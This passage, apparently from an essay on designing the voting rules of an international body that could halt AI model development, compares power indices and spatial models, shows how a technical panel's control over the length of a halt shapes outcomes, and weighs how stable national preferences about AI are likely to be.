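| Fixed terms of 3 months, five votes to start or renew | 3 months |
| Fixed terms of 3 months, five votes to prevent or end | 6 months |

Under either of the first two rules, the result depends on what the panel wants, so a panel that thinks 4 months is right will get 4 months. If the members can amend the length by simple majority before the final vote, they choose 4 months whatever the panel wants, because that is the middle member's ideal. Five members prefer 4 months to no halt, so 4 months also passes a final vote under the adoption rule.

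Fixed terms also limit the panel. If each term lasts 3 months and needs five votes, the halt ends after one term, because six members support the first term but only three want to extend the halt to 6 months. If ending the halt needs five votes instead, it continues to 6 months, because only four members want to stop after the first term. All seven then prefer stopping to continuing to 9 months.

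The treaty's drafters still decide the length of a term, which gives them some of the agenda setter's power, but they choose it before anyone knows which model the halt will affect. This is a better use of the veil of ignorance than treating the panel's right to choose the length as irrelevant.

Members also have unequal influence over the length. When the panel gets almost 6 months under the adoption rule, Napel and Widgrén's sensitivity measure assigns power only to the member who wants 3 months, whereas the Banzhaf measure still assigns all seven members the same value.

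### Why yes/no findings suit the indices better

Felsenthal and Machover's theorem linking strategic power to the Banzhaf measure requires proposals that do not depend on the members' preferences. A vote on a factual finding comes closer to meeting this condition than a vote on a negotiated law. If the treaty specifies the test, the passing score and the length of the resulting halt, the panel has little room to write a proposal that takes advantage of the pivotal member. It can only find that the threshold was crossed or that it was not, so an index that counts how often a member's vote changes the result leaves out much less than it would in a dispute over terms.

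Even then, the panel has some control over the agenda, because it may choose which models to test, how hard to look for dangerous capabilities and when to report. A panel that expects to lose a vote can wait for stronger evidence or a more favourable council. If the panel can only send or withhold a finding, a composite game represents this right well enough as a veto. If it can also define the threshold in the finding itself, it is again choosing the terms that the council votes on.

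The actual procedures mostly mix findings with terms. The Commission's decision to classify a model is close to a yes/no finding, but in a delegated act the Commission chooses a new number. In the US–China draft, a pause lasts until the technical body considers the run safe, so that body controls the length of the pause as well as the yes/no decision to start it, unless a government vetoes the pause. The director-general also chooses the new value in an emergency change of threshold.

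A power index is most useful for comparing voting rules when the finding, the panel and the consequences are the same. If two proposals also differ in who can set the terms, even a large difference in Banzhaf measures may matter less than a short clause about amendments. In the seven-member example, allowing amendments shortens the halt by 2 months under the adoption rule without changing any member's Banzhaf measure for the final vote.

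### Are preferences about AI stable enough to design around?

Countries with leading AI companies have more to lose from a halt than countries without them. This difference may last several years, because data centres, chip factories and skilled workers cannot quickly move elsewhere. Scher and colleagues rely on such reasoning when they give the United States and China control of the Executive Council. They expect both to remain the main actors for the foreseeable future, and argue that no agreement can work without them.

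A treaty written without regard to these facts might never come into force. If Luxembourg and the United States had equal votes on the council, an American government that expected to be outvoted would probably refuse to join. As in the EU's treaty negotiations, Garrett and Tsebelis's approach is the better guide to which rule governments will accept.

The case against stability is also strong. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about a ninth as much in two years and less than a two-hundredth in five. Countries that cannot build an advanced model now might be able to build one then. A government could also change its mind after a serious accident, or after its companies fall behind and a halt becomes a way to stop foreign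 rivals.

The draft itself depends on such a change. According to the draft, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough, as of mid-2025, to agree to a halt. If they later sign such a treaty, their views will have changed a great deal, and their present positions will be a poor guide to how they will vote in the council.

Preferences may also depend on whose model is at stake, since a government might oppose a halt for its own company and welcome one for a competitor. Its behaviour would then be predictable once the target is known, but not when the treaty is written. A finding against one company may have one committed opponent, while a general halt may have three. In the earlier table, the first has an 11 per cent chance of taking effect under the adoption rule and the second has none.

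Both sides are therefore right about different parts of the design. The interests of the present AI powers matter to whether they will sign, but it would be unwise to fix their current positions in the voting weights of a permanent body. Of the two drafts, the council of two follows the present balance of AI capability, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives equal votes to 15 members, although five of them have permanent seats because of the political settlement of 1945.

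Regular review is a partial solution. The US–China draft provides for a conference every three years, open to all parties, and allows the Executive Council to grow. But amendments need the consensus of the existing council. If China or the United States lost its lead in AI, it could still refuse to share its veto, much as governments in the EU refused to give up voting rules that favoured them. If designers expect the balance of power to change, they might make the special seats expire unless the parties renew them, so that the original holders do not keep their seats by default.

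### Questions for each method

A designer using a power index should first check which actors it includes. An index that covers only seven governments can show them as equally powerful even if a panel it leaves out holds half the total power. The designer should then check whether the result measures members' shares of power, the chance of reaching a decision, or the power to block one, and should recalculate the figures with correlated votes, absences and a few plausible groups of permanent opponents. If the preferred rule stays the same, the dispute over treating votes as coin tosses matters little for that choice, but otherwise the index has not settled which rule to use.

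A designer who uses a spatial model needs to know where the members' ideal points come from and whether the conclusion would hold if two or three of them moved. The designer also needs to know whether the status quo will stay where it is. A fixed compute threshold becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation. A government that is content to block a new threshold this year may therefore have good reason to accept one in two years, even if its own views have not changed.

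A designer who uses an index that combines a voting rule and a bargaining model should check whether it measures success or sensitivity. A small country that merely shares the technical panel's views could score highly on success but zero on sensitivity, if changing its views would not change the outcome. The designer also needs to justify the probabilities assigned to different thresholds or lengths of halt.

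Before using any of these methods, the designer should write down what happens if the panel reports nothing, if members stay away and if the deadline passes without a vote. The designer should also ask who can choose or amend the threshold and the length of a halt.
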